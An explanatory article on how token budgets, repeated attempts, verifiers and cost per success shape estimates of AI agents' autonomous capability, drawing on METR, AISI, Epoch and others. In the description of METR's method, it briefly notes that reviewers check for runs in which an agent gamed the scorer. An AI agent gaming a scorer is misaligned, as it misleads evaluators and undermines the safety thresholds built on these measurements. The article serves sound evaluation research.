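# Inference compute and cost parity in estimates of what AI agents can do on their own

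## What an estimate of autonomous capability measures, and where inference compute enters

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, so that it can act, see the results and continue without human help. Researchers estimate what agents can do on their own by giving them tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and counting how often they succeed. Forecasters use these estimates to predict AI progress, and many developers have committed to using such measurements to decide which safeguards a model needs. The results depend on the model, the tasks and how much computation the evaluators let the agent use while it works. Researchers call this computation inference compute, or test-time compute, to distinguish it from the computation used to train the model.

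Much of the public evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body.

### One run of an agent

A language model only produces text, so evaluators wrap it in a program, called a scaffold, that turns the text into actions. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) used a simple scaffold for most of their models. The model writes a command in Python or for the command line. The scaffold runs it on a virtual machine and returns the output, which the model uses to write its next command. This continues until the model submits an answer or the run hits a usage limit. Code then scores the result. A trajectory is an agent's run on one task, from first action to last.

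Evaluators need some limit, because an agent can get stuck on a task it has no realistic chance of finishing, and a single bad command can hang forever. *Setting Limits*, a page in the manual for AISI's open-source evaluation software Inspect, describes several. Evaluators can cap clock time, or working time, which excludes time spent waiting for an overloaded model provider. They can also cap the number of messages in the conversation, the number of turns (calls to the model), or the cost in dollars. Research on inference compute usually uses tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write text. An agent's token budget is the most tokens it may use on one trajectory, counting input, output and reasoning unless the evaluators state otherwise.

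When a run hits its limit, Inspect stops it and scores whatever is there instead of treating the run as an error. It nearly always marks that work incorrect, so an agent that was five minutes from a working solution gets the same zero as one that never understood the task.

Evaluators also decide how many answers an agent may submit. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen, Coppock and colleagues, 2026) lets models submit repeatedly, using either their own judgement or a minimal signal about correctness to guide the next attempt. Other evaluators run several separate attempts and count the task as solved if any of them succeeds (pass@k), or submit only the attempt that a test, a model or a person ranks highest (best-of-n). Many models also have a reasoning-effort setting, which changes how much reasoning they write before each action. A higher setting uses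 more tokens per call, so the same token budget allows fewer turns.

Generous token limits make evaluations large. The full evaluation in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* runs each of 107 tasks five times, with a budget of 50 million tokens per run. The total is nearly 27 billion tokens if every run uses its whole budget.

### How METR computes a time horizon

An agent's success rate on a test depends on which tasks the test includes, and it is hard to relate to work outside the test. METR's time horizon instead measures capability by task length, defined as the time a skilled human needs to do the task. The horizon is the length at which a fitted curve predicts that the agent will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%.

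METR reports that its Time Horizon 1.1 suite has 228 tasks, which vary widely in length. In one task from the original suite, the agent identifies which of four file names is a shell script, which takes a person three seconds. In a 56-minute task, it writes a script to convert data from one format to another, and in an eight-hour task, it tries to make a trading simulation run thirty times faster.

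METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR estimates the length of a task. For most tasks, METR pays professionals with about five years of relevant experience to do the work as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agent. The length of the task is the geometric mean of the successful times. For example, successful times of 30, 60 and 120 minutes give a length of 60 minutes, while their ordinary average is 70. When METR lacks reliable times, it uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks.

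The agent then attempts each task six times independently, with a token and time limit on each run. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent gamed the scorer, and they check whether the token budget was sufficient. Kwa and colleagues set their budget high enough for success rates to level off. Every run counts as a pass or a fail. For tasks with a graded score, the pass mark is set to represent human performance.

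METR next fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve for probabilities, to the results of each agent. Kwa and colleagues give it as

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where *p* is the probability of success and *t* is the human time for the task. The fit finds two numbers for each agent, *h* and *β*. On a task whose human time equals *h*, the bracket is zero and *p* is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The slope *β* determines how fast success falls off as tasks get longer. Setting *p* to 0.8 and solving for *t* gives the 80% horizon, which is *h* divided by 4 to the power 1/*β*.

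Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. If an agent has a 50% horizon of two hours and an 80% horizon one-fifth as long, 24 minutes, the curve also predicts that it will succeed at a ten-hour task 20% of the time, because the curve is symmetrical in the logarithm of time.

### What the horizon leaves open

The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people. METR rejects the common reading that an agent with a two-hour horizon can work unattended for two hours, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A two-hour horizon also does not mean that the agent has an even chance on every two-hour task. METR put the horizon of GPT-5, an OpenAI model of 2025, at about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it found that GPT-5 always succeeded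 at about a third, always failed at another third, and had results that varied from run to run on the rest.

The human in question is also new to the work. Kwa and colleagues had outside contractors make some real repairs to METR's code, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. One repair took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81 minutes.

Horizons are rough estimates. When METR introduced the current suite, before a later correction to its analysis, it put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729. Only 5 of the suite's 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured human times. Since May 2026 METR has warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a newer METR update published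 in November, adds far longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review.

Outside reanalyses have found weak points in the human times as well. METR counts only successful human attempts. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) accounted for failed attempts too and got horizons 28% to 47% higher, but the doubling rate changed by less than 10% in every variation. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) dropped the assumption that difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time, and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from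 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains.

Errors in the human times matter less in a comparison of two budgets for the same agent. Both budgets are tested on the same tasks with the same human times, so a general over- or underestimate largely cancels out. Fithian's flat stretch still affects the comparison, because a horizon that crosses it can jump for little reason.

METR's formula has no term for the budget. The fitted *h* describes a model in a particular scaffold under particular limits, and if higher limits turn failures into successes, *h* rises even though the model hasn't changed. Evaluators can measure the budget's effect with a success curve, which plots success rate or score against inference compute or money spent. They can run the agent separately at each budget, or do one set of runs with a large budget and calculate the share that had succeeded by each smaller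 amount. AISI's *More compute, more capability* uses the second method for cyber tasks.

Counting this way is much cheaper, but it can mislead. METR (2026) points out that the two methods are comparable only if the agent's behaviour depends only on what has happened so far. An agent that knows its budget may adjust its approach to fit, just as a person with a day to finish a job works differently from someone with a week.

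### From tokens to dollars

Providers charge per million tokens, and they charge more for output tokens than for input tokens. AISI notes that by February 2026 all the major providers counted reasoning as output.

In a long agent run, nearly all the tokens are input. The model keeps no memory between calls, so at every turn the scaffold resends the instructions, the earlier commands and their results. The provider can cache text it has already processed and charge much less for reading it again.

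Suppose a run lasts 100 turns and starts from instructions of 2,000 tokens. At each turn the model writes 500 tokens, reasoning included, and the tools return 1,500, so the history grows by 2,000 tokens a turn. The first call reads 2,000 tokens, the second 4,000 and the hundredth 200,000. That adds up to 10.1 million tokens of input, against 50,000 of output. AISI's manual gives sample prices for Claude Sonnet 5.5, an Anthropic model, and at those prices the bill looks like this:

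| Kind of token | Number | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input, written to the cache | 200,000 | $2.50 | $0.50 |
| Cached input, read again | 9,900,000 | $0.10 | $0.99 |
| Output, including reasoning | 50,000 | $10.00 | $0.50 |
| Total | 10,150,000 | | $1.99 |

Without a cache, all input would be charged at the ordinary rate of $2 per million tokens, and the run would cost $20.70. A run of 200 turns costs $5.98 with the cache. It uses about four times as much input as a run of 100 turns, because the model processes the whole history again on each turn. Scaffolds can slow this growth by dropping or summarising old parts of the history.

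A token budget is a poor guide to cost unless the evaluators also state the model, its prices and which tokens they count. At AISI's sample prices for GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper OpenAI model, the same 10.15 million tokens cost 15 cents. Inspect can count all tokens, only output tokens, or a weighted sum, such as a tenth of the input tokens plus all the output tokens. The run in the table would use 10.15 million tokens of its budget under the first rule, 50,000 under the second and 1.06 million under the third.

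The provider's bill may also omit some costs. METR argues that expenditure should ideally include every cost of the work. If an agent trains small models as part of its task, the total should include the cost of the processors used for those experiments.

### The choice of budget

Developers and regulators use capability thresholds, stated levels of ability at which they require extra safeguards. Suppose one of them sets a threshold at an 80% time horizon of two hours on cyber tasks. AISI measured one recent model at around 40 minutes with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task, and at around four hours with 50 million. Changing only the token budget therefore moves the model from well below the threshold to well above it.

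Evaluators can give every agent the same fixed budget in tokens or dollars. They can use cost parity, which lets the agent spend as much as a human expert would cost for the same result, so the budget grows with the length of the task. They can also leave the budget open and keep raising it for as long as the agent improves. In METR's notation, an agent's score is a function *s*<sub>A</sub>(*x*) of its expenditure *x*, and a human's score is *s*<sub>H</sub>(*x*). A fixed budget requires evaluators to choose *x*. Cost parity requires a human completion time and a wage for each task, and an open budget leads to a definite score only if *s*<sub>A</sub>(*x*) levels off.

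## How repeated attempts, selection and longer runs raise success rates

Evaluators can spend a larger budget on several independent attempts at a task (parallel scaling) or on one longer run (serial scaling). Parallel scaling is easier to analyse because evaluators can calculate its effect on a task from the success rate of a single attempt.

### Several attempts at one task

Suppose an agent solves a task with probability *p* each time it tries, and no attempt affects another. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, so *k* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. In every other case the agent succeeds at least once:

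$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

An agent that succeeds on 10% of its attempts at a task has a 41% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, 65% in ten and 88% in twenty. The gains shrink because a later attempt matters only if all the earlier ones failed. But each attempt multiplies the chance that all have failed by the same factor, here 0.9, so the failure rate on a single task falls exponentially.

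Evaluators don't know *p*. They know only that *c* of their *n* runs succeeded. The obvious estimate puts *c*/*n* in place of *p*, but it comes out too low on average, as *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) points out. An observed rate that is too low by some amount raises the estimated chance of failure by more than an equal error in the other direction lowers it. An unbiased estimator counts groups of runs instead:

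$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of possible groups of *k* runs that contain no success. If one run in six succeeds, there are 20 ways to choose three of the six, and 10 of them leave out the success. The estimate of pass@3 is therefore 50%, while the obvious method gives 42%. The estimator needs at least *k* runs, so METR's six runs per task are too few to estimate pass@10 directly.

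### Tasks of unequal difficulty

The formula goes badly wrong if *p* is an average across a benchmark's many tasks. Much of the research on repeated attempts builds on *Large Language Monkeys*, by Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), who ran models up to 10,000 times per problem on four sets of mathematics and programming problems. They also tested an agent on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real issues from software projects, with up to 250 attempts per issue, each a complete trajectory.

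DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, an open model released in 2024, solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt per issue, 29.6% with five and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. If the model had had the same 15.9% chance of solving every issue on each attempt, it would have solved 58% of them with five attempts and nearly all with 250.

The shortfall comes from the hard issues. After a few attempts the agent has solved most of the easy ones, and what remains has a much lower success rate than the original average. Suppose the success rates in a benchmark are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average failure rate after *k* attempts is then

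$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^k\,dp = \frac{1}{k+1}$$

If the chance *p* that an attempt succeeds is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across a set of tasks, a single attempt at each task fails half the time on average. With nine independent attempts per task, the average chance that all of them fail is 10%, and it takes 99 attempts to reduce it to 1%. For a single task with *p* = 0.5, the chance that all nine attempts fail is only 0.2%.

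Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, proved the general version, in which the result depends on how many tasks have success rates very close to zero. If the density of tasks near *p* = 0 is proportional to *p*<sup>*b*−1</sup>, the average failure rate after *k* attempts eventually falls in proportion to *k*<sup>−*b*</sup>. When success rates are spread evenly, *b* = 1, so doubling the attempts halves the failures. With more very hard tasks, *b* might be one half, and halving the failures takes four times as many attempts. *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) derives the same kind of power law by drawing task difficulties from a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1.

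Schaeffer and colleagues also checked the explanation against Brown and colleagues' data on 128 competition mathematics problems. The failure rate on each problem fell exponentially, as the single-task formula predicts, while the average across the problems followed a power law.

Brown and colleagues described their own curves with an exponentiated power law. They call the share of problems solved by at least one attempt coverage, *c*, and fit it as

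$$c \approx \exp(a\,k^{b})$$

with negative *a* and *b* for each model and set of problems. The fit is good for most of their curves but poor for some, especially on formal proofs. With several models, coverage grew almost in a straight line against the logarithm of the number of attempts, so each tenfold increase in spending added a similar number of percentage points.

Models from the same family had curves of similar shape, shifted sideways, so a weaker model needed roughly a constant multiple of a stronger one's attempts to reach the same coverage. But none of the Pythia models, a family of small open models, solved any of the competitive programming problems in 10,000 attempts.

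### Ten attempts and the time horizon

If all tasks of the same length were equally hard, repeated attempts would lengthen time horizons enormously. Ten attempts reach 50% when (1 − *p*)<sup>10</sup> = 0.5, which gives *p* = 6.7%. The new 50% horizon is therefore the task length at which a single attempt succeeds 6.7% of the time. Solving METR's logistic formula for *t* gives

$$t = h\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

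At *p* = 6.7%, the ratio in brackets is 13.9. A slope *β* of 0.86 makes the 80% horizon one-fifth of the 50% horizon, which is in the middle of the range that Kwa and colleagues found. With that slope, the new horizon is 21 times the old one, a gain of 4.4 doublings, so a two-hour horizon would become about 43 hours. Across the whole range, the gain is between 3.8 and 4.9 doublings.

Repeated attempts help less when tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, as real tasks do. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeds on about a third of tasks near its time horizon and always fails on another third, so repeated attempts change neither result. On the remaining third, if each attempt has an even chance of success, ten attempts raise the chance of at least one success from 50% to 99.9%. Overall success therefore rises from a half to about two thirds. If the slope of success against task length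 stays the same, the new horizon is 2.2 times as long. This is a gain of just over one doubling, compared with 4.4 if all tasks of the same length were equally hard.

The estimate of two thirds may be too low, because six runs are too few to show that an agent can never solve a task. A task with a 6.7% success rate fails six times in a row 66% of the time, and would then be counted among the tasks that always fail. With ten new attempts, the agent would have a 50% chance of solving it at least once. If half of the failing third were like this, ten attempts would raise overall success to about 75%. Evaluators can find out only by making many more runs on the tasks that have failed so far.

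### Choosing among the attempts

A correct answer among the attempts is useful only if someone can identify it. Selection works best for formal proofs, because a proof checker accepts only valid ones. Thorough software tests are almost as reliable, but in other domains selection can fail almost completely.

Brown and colleagues tested three ways of selecting answers to mathematics word problems without an automatic checker. They chose the most common answer, the answer that a reward model (a model trained to score responses) rated highest, or the winner of a vote weighted by those ratings. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model, increasing the samples per problem from 100 to 10,000 raised coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sample, from 82.9% to 98.4%. The success rate of the best selection method rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

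Voting is bound to level off here, because an answer that appears once in a thousand samples doesn't affect which answer is most common. A better selector might have done more. Brown and colleagues read 105 correct responses to easier word problems and found valid reasoning in over 90% of them, even on problems the model rarely got right, so a good checker could usually have recognised a correct answer by its reasoning.

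Even a fairly accurate checker limits how far repeated attempts can raise the success rate. Suppose an agent's answer is right 10% of the time, and a checker accepts 95% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. In 100 attempts, the checker will accept on average 9.5 right answers and 4.5 wrong ones, so an accepted answer is right 68% of the time, however many attempts the agent makes.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) works out this case in general. Let *τ* be the share of right answers that the checker accepts and *f* the share of wrong ones. The chance that an attempt is both right and accepted is *τp*, and the chance that the checker accepts it at all is *s* = *τp* + *f*(1 − *p*). If the agent submits an accepted answer at random, and nothing when the checker rejects them all, its success rate after *N* attempts is

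$$S_N = \frac{\tau p}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right)$$

| Attempts | Right, perfect checker | Right, imperfect checker | Wrong answer submitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 5% |
| 5 | 41% | 36% | 17% |
| 10 | 65% | 53% | 25% |
| 20 | 88% | 65% | 31% |
| 50 | 99% | 68% | 32% |

With few attempts, the imperfect checker does nearly as well as a perfect one, so a small test of best-of-n can overstate how well the method will work at scale. Beyond 20 attempts, making more attempts improves results very little.

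Reducing false acceptances raises the ceiling. If the checker accepted 0.5% of wrong answers instead of 5%, an accepted answer would be right 95% of the time. Running the same checker again on the same answer helps less than an independent check would, because its verdicts are correlated. A harder task lowers the ceiling: at *p* = 1%, the original checker's accepted answers are right only 16% of the time.

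On a mixed set of tasks, the accepted answers get worse as the attempts go on. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) showed this with short programming problems in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They selected answers with each benchmark's ordinary tests, then scored them with a much larger set. Weaker models produced more answers that passed the ordinary tests but failed the larger set. For some of these models, answers that passed the ordinary tests were right less often than a single unfiltered attempt by GPT-4o, a stronger model, and no number of attempts would have closed that gap.

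They also give a simple model of the process, with figures from Llama 3.1 8B. It treats 58% of tasks as easy, with an 87% success rate, and the rest as hard, with a 13% rate. The tests accept every right answer and a quarter of the wrong ones. On the first attempt, the agent has a 56% chance of an accepted right answer and an 11% chance of an accepted wrong one. If the tests reject that attempt, the chance that the task is easy drops from 58% to 17%. A second attempt then has a 26% chance of an accepted right answer and a 19% chance of an accepted wrong one. If that is rejected too, the chances on the third are 15% and 21%, so an accepted answer is more likely to be wrong than right.

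The best number of attempts depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Stroebl and colleagues gave one point for each right answer and subtracted zero to eight points for each wrong answer the checker accepted. With a penalty of four, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they compared, even though they treated computation as free. With low penalties, some models gained from many more attempts because their rate of false acceptances rose more slowly. The researchers found no explanation for this difference between models. All of this work used short programs and models from 2024 or earlier. The ceiling applies to any checker that accepts some wrong answers, but its height has to be measured for each checker and agent.

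### When pass@k is a fair measure

Pass@k is a fair measure when the user can reliably recognise success and failed attempts do no harm. A mathematician with a proof checker can discard a thousand failed proofs and keep the valid one. An attacker with a private copy of a program can try one exploit after another until the program crashes, without anyone seeing the failures. A single-attempt success rate would understate the risk from such an attacker.

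Counting a task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds is a poor measure for an agent that sends emails, moves money or changes a live database, because the failed attempts take effect too. It also overstates what an attacker can do on a network where the first clumsy attempt sets off an alarm. For a research report or a business plan, the user may need an expert to read all ten versions to find out which one, if any, is good.

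Benchmarks tend to hide these problems because the code that scores the answers also selects them, which makes the selection look perfect. Stroebl and colleagues noticed the false acceptances only because they used different tests for selection and for scoring. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the issues in SWE-bench Lite had tests that could give different verdicts on the same code. With 250 attempts, a wrong solution has many chances to pass by luck. This seems to have made little difference here, since their results were similar without those issues.

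### What a longer run adds

An agent that starts a fresh attempt loses what it learned in the previous one, such as how a program is organised and which repair doesn't work, while a longer run lets it build on that information. The agent can also reason for longer before it acts, run its code, read the error message and try again. When the history grows too long for the model to process, the scaffold can replace old parts with a summary so that the agent can continue.

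This matters most on tasks with many dependent steps. METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that only someone who knows what has already been tried can understand. METR does not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because many people or agents could work on them separately.

Suppose a task has ten steps, and the agent gets each one right 70% of the time. A run with no chance to correct mistakes succeeds 2.8% of the time. An agent that starts over after every mistake will try about 115 steps on average before it completes the task. An agent that notices each mistake and repeats only the failed step needs about 14. Restarting can therefore substitute for error recovery, but it takes about eight times as many steps in this example, and the ratio grows as the task gets longer.

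The example assumes that the agent notices its mistakes. If it misunderstands the task at the start, a longer run may only build on the misunderstanding, while a restart gives it a real chance to take a different approach. Summaries can also omit a detail that later matters. Long runs also cost more per turn. At the sample prices used earlier, one run of 200 turns costs $5.98, while two runs of 100 turns cost $3.98 in total.

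Dong and Shigida (2026), in *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning*, compared repeated attempts with agent runs, allowing each method to spend up to $2 per problem. They used 216 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, all published after the tested models were released. One method repeatedly asked the model for a complete solution, with no tools and no memory of earlier attempts. Another gave the whole budget to a single run of SWE-agent, a coding agent that could write, run and debug programs in a terminal. A third split the budget between three independent runs of the agent.

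Independent sampling solved more problems at every spending level, for every model and in all three difficulty divisions. It also solved more when Dong and Shigida counted calls to the model instead of dollars, so the cost of long histories doesn't explain the whole gap. They had GPT-4.1, another language model, classify the failures in unsuccessful agent runs. The most common problem, at 19.3%, was an algorithm too slow for the contest's time limit. In another 7.4%, the agent kept adjusting an approach that didn't work.

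The comparison favours sampling in one important way, because the official Codeforces judge checked every sampled solution and counted the problem as solved if any passed. A single agent run gave the judge only one solution, and the split budget gave it three. Sampling therefore had a perfect selector over dozens of attempts, with no cost counted for selection. Resubmission, which McFadyen and colleagues allowed in their evaluations, would narrow this difference, because the agent would keep its context and get another try.

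Contest problems also suit sampling because they can be stated briefly, often depend on finding one key idea, and involve no large codebase. Dong and Shigida tested only one agent framework, and they expect agents to keep their advantage in software engineering, where finding the right file and running the tests are part of the work. Their result is good evidence against assuming that an agent with tools always makes better use of a budget, but it has little bearing on METR's longer tasks, which a model could rarely solve in one reply.

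A budget can also combine the two methods. Dong and Shigida point out that if the cost of a run grows faster than its benefit, there is a best length at which to stop and start again. In their measurements on one easy problem, the agent's cost rose almost as the square of the number of calls, and the best length was much shorter than an unlimited run. The best length would be much greater for a task with many dependent steps.

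### Cost per success

A success rate alone cannot show whether an improvement was worth its price. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, divide the expected cost of an attempt, *C*, by its probability of success, *R*:

$$v = \frac{C}{R}$$

If attempts are independent, an agent needs 1/*R* of them on average to succeed, so *v* is the average cost of one correct result. If the agent never succeeds, *v* is infinite.

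Suppose the 100-turn run, which costs $1.99, succeeds 25% of the time, and a 200-turn run, which costs $5.98, succeeds 50% of the time. The longer run doubles the success rate but raises the cost per success from $7.96 to $11.96. Repeating the short run is the better use of money if the user can recognise success and failures are harmless, but the long run is better if only one attempt is possible.

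The cost per success should also include the cost of checking answers. If a reviewer paid $60 an hour spends ten minutes on each answer, every attempt costs another $10. The short run then costs $47.96 per success and the long run $31.96, so the long run becomes cheaper.

On a single task, an agent that stops as soon as it succeeds has the same cost per success however many attempts it is allowed. Across a set of tasks, the cost per success rises with the number of attempts allowed, because the extra money is spent on the tasks the agent is least likely to solve. Erol and colleagues keep the average cost finite by assuming that a human expert does the task whenever that is cheaper.

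By this measure, the simple ways of spending more at inference did badly. Erol and colleagues had the lightweight and large models in their study, released in 2024, answer each question three or four times, then took the most common answer. This saved nothing on any of six sets of questions, ranging from arithmetic to graduate-level science. Asking the models to criticise and revise their own answers saved 25% on the science questions, 7% on a test of social bias, and nothing on the other four sets.

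Better models made more difference than repeated sampling. Between May 2024 and February 2025, the cost of a correct answer on one set of competition mathematics problems halved about every 2.6 months, mostly because new reasoning models solved far more of the problems, though they cost more per token. Repeated sampling can still save money when one model is much cheaper than another. In Brown and colleagues' comparison on SWE-bench Lite, five attempts per issue with DeepSeek's model cost $10.80 in total and solved 29.6% of the issues. One attempt per issue with Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $51 in total and solved 26.7%.

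Cost per success suits a user who can keep paying until the work is done. Dong and Shigida show that a user with a fixed budget should instead repeat whichever method has the highest −ln(1 − *p*)/*c*, where *p* is the chance that an attempt succeeds and *c* is its cost. The two measures nearly agree when success is rare, but they can rank agents differently when success is more common. Suppose one agent costs $1 per attempt and succeeds 90% of the time, while another costs 10 cents and succeeds 10% of the time. The cheaper agent has the lower cost per success, at $1.00 against $1.11. But with a budget of $1, the expensive agent has a 90% chance of success, while the cheaper agent has only a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts.

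## The case for a fixed, stated budget

A developer that can recognise correct answers can raise its model's score by paying for more attempts, so the score means little unless the developer also states what it spent. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of AlphaCode, a system for solving programming contest problems. Its accuracy rose from almost zero with one attempt per problem to over 15% with 1,000 attempts and over 30% with a million.

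Leaving costs unstated had already led researchers to credit planning and reflection with gains that plain retrying could match. By early 2024, developers had claimed top results for several agents on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. Some agents debugged their own code, some searched through alternative programs, and some wrote reflections on their errors before trying again. Kapoor and colleagues re-ran three of them alongside a much simpler method. It prompted GPT-4 for a solution up to five times, with slightly more randomness each time, and stopped once the code passed the example tests. The best of the three agents was not significantly more accurate than the simple method. Two cost over 50% more, and the third cost over 50 times more.

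Kapoor and colleagues recommend plotting accuracy against cost. A fixed budget gives only one point per model on that plot, but it compares every model at the same budget, and other researchers can repeat the test without paying for the whole curve.

Different budgets can easily make a comparison between agents misleading. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) tested agents on 39 security puzzles with a cap of $2.10 per attempt, then used the same runs to calculate how many puzzles each agent would have solved with $0.80. DeepSeek v4 Flash, a cheap open model, beat Claude Opus 4.8 by 12 percentage points when both had $2.10 and by 20 points when both had $0.80. Comparing DeepSeek's 76% at $0.80 with Claude's 74% at $2.10 would make the models look about equal.

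Failures need a stated budget too. *When Success Rates Mislead*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, contrasts a task that remains unsolved after $10,000 of tokens with one that the evaluators abandoned after $2. Both would appear as 0% in a table of success rates.

### Two budgets for the same mathematics problems

In 2026 AI developers announced solutions to several open problems in mathematics, often without disclosing how many problems they had tried or what they had spent. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, aims to measure this ability under controlled conditions. Bloom, a mathematician, chose 68 conjectures posed or popularised by Paul Erdős. All were open in August 2026 and important enough that a human solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. An AI agent must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language that lets a computer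 check the proof.

Epoch AI, the research institute that runs the FrontierMath Erdős benchmark, gives every model one attempt at each of the 68 conjectures. The attempt ends when the agent has a verified proof, has spent $300 or has worked for 72 hours. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports results for five models. GPT-6 Astra, then an unreleased OpenAI model, solved two conjectures, and the other four models solved none.

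Epoch also made less systematic attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different agent setups. Across all attempts, including the official run, Astra solved five conjectures:

| Conjecture | Official run | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Solved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Solved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | Over budget, not counted | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
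| 548 | Not solved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Not solved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Finding the five solutions took more than $220,000 of computation, compared with roughly $20,000 for the official run. Most of the extra spending produced no solutions. Epoch completed 172 attempts at 56 of the other conjectures, and all of them failed.

The official score, 2 of 68, is the right figure for comparing Astra with another model or for predicting the result of one $300 attempt at a similar problem. Adamczewski and Bloom use it to estimate an expected cost of about $10,000 per solution. The score also looks repeatable, since all ten attempts at conjectures 74 and 126 succeeded for less than $300 each, although the agent setups varied.

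The larger count, 5 of 68, is better evidence of which problems Astra can solve. But it cost more than $44,000 per conjecture and depends on how often Epoch retried each one. Epoch reports no extra attempts for the other four models, so comparing Astra's five with their zero would partly measure differences in Epoch's spending.

Neither figure is an upper limit on what AI can do. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's results page, lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved, with or without AI, by 29 October. Many of those solutions came from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs that month. Mathematicians can use that count to see how much remains open, but it can't be used to rank models because the problems weren't solved under a common budget.

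### What low caps miss

The main objection to fixed budgets is that evaluators have set them too low. In March 2026, AISI and Irregular tested this on their private cyber tasks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes budgets of 50 million tokens per run at AISI and 1,000 turns at Irregular. Recent models productively used 10 to 50 times as many tokens as evaluations in the field typically allowed.

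In AISI's tests, models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Success rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million. On a logarithmic curve, gaining another five points or so would take a further 50 million tokens per run.

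Low token caps did less harm with older models, which tended to lose track of their work or fail to recover from mistakes, and so mostly wasted extra tokens. Newer models keep making progress for longer, so a cap that was ample for one generation can be too low for the next. AISI later pointed out that such a cap cuts off the longest tasks first.

The larger budgets were not very expensive. At 50 million tokens, AISI paid about $10 per run on average and never more than $60. Irregular's average cost at 1,000 turns ranged from under $1 on easy challenges to nearly $100 on a few hard ones. But running 100 tasks ten times each would cost about $10,000 per model at AISI's average.

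This is strong evidence against low caps on cyber tasks, though AISI warns that its samples were too small to determine the exact curves and that other fields may differ. It is weaker evidence against fixed budgets, because an evaluator could fix the budget at 50 million tokens instead of 2 million. But 50 million may soon be too low as well. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which covers longer simulated attacks on whole networks, found gains of up to 59% between 10 million and 100 million tokens.

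If evaluators keep raising the budget, new scores are no longer comparable with old ones. AISI still uses 2.5 million tokens for its series of cyber time horizons, and ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reports that this is to keep results comparable. Even with that cap, AISI found that two recent models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, nearly always succeeded on the longest tasks in the suite. Scores from a low fixed budget can thus remain useful for tracking change after they stop being good estimates of what a model can do.

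### The budget with the lowest cost per success

AISI and Irregular suggest choosing the budget at which the cost per success is lowest. On their difficult challenges, the cost per success fell as the budget grew and then rose.

A made-up example shows why. An evaluator runs an agent 100 times on hard tasks. Two runs succeed when they have spent $2, another 18 at $5, ten at $10, five at $20 and five at $50. The remaining 60 never succeed. Each run stops when it succeeds or reaches the cap:

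| Cap per run | Successes | Total cost | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | 2 | $200 | $100.00 |
| $5 | 20 | $494 | $24.70 |
| $10 | 30 | $894 | $29.80 |
| $20 | 35 | $1,594 | $45.54 |
| $50 | 40 | $3,544 | $88.60 |

With a $2 cap, the evaluator pays for 98 failed runs, 38 of which would have succeeded with more money. With a $50 cap, most of the money goes to runs in which the agent has made a fatal mistake or can't solve the problem.

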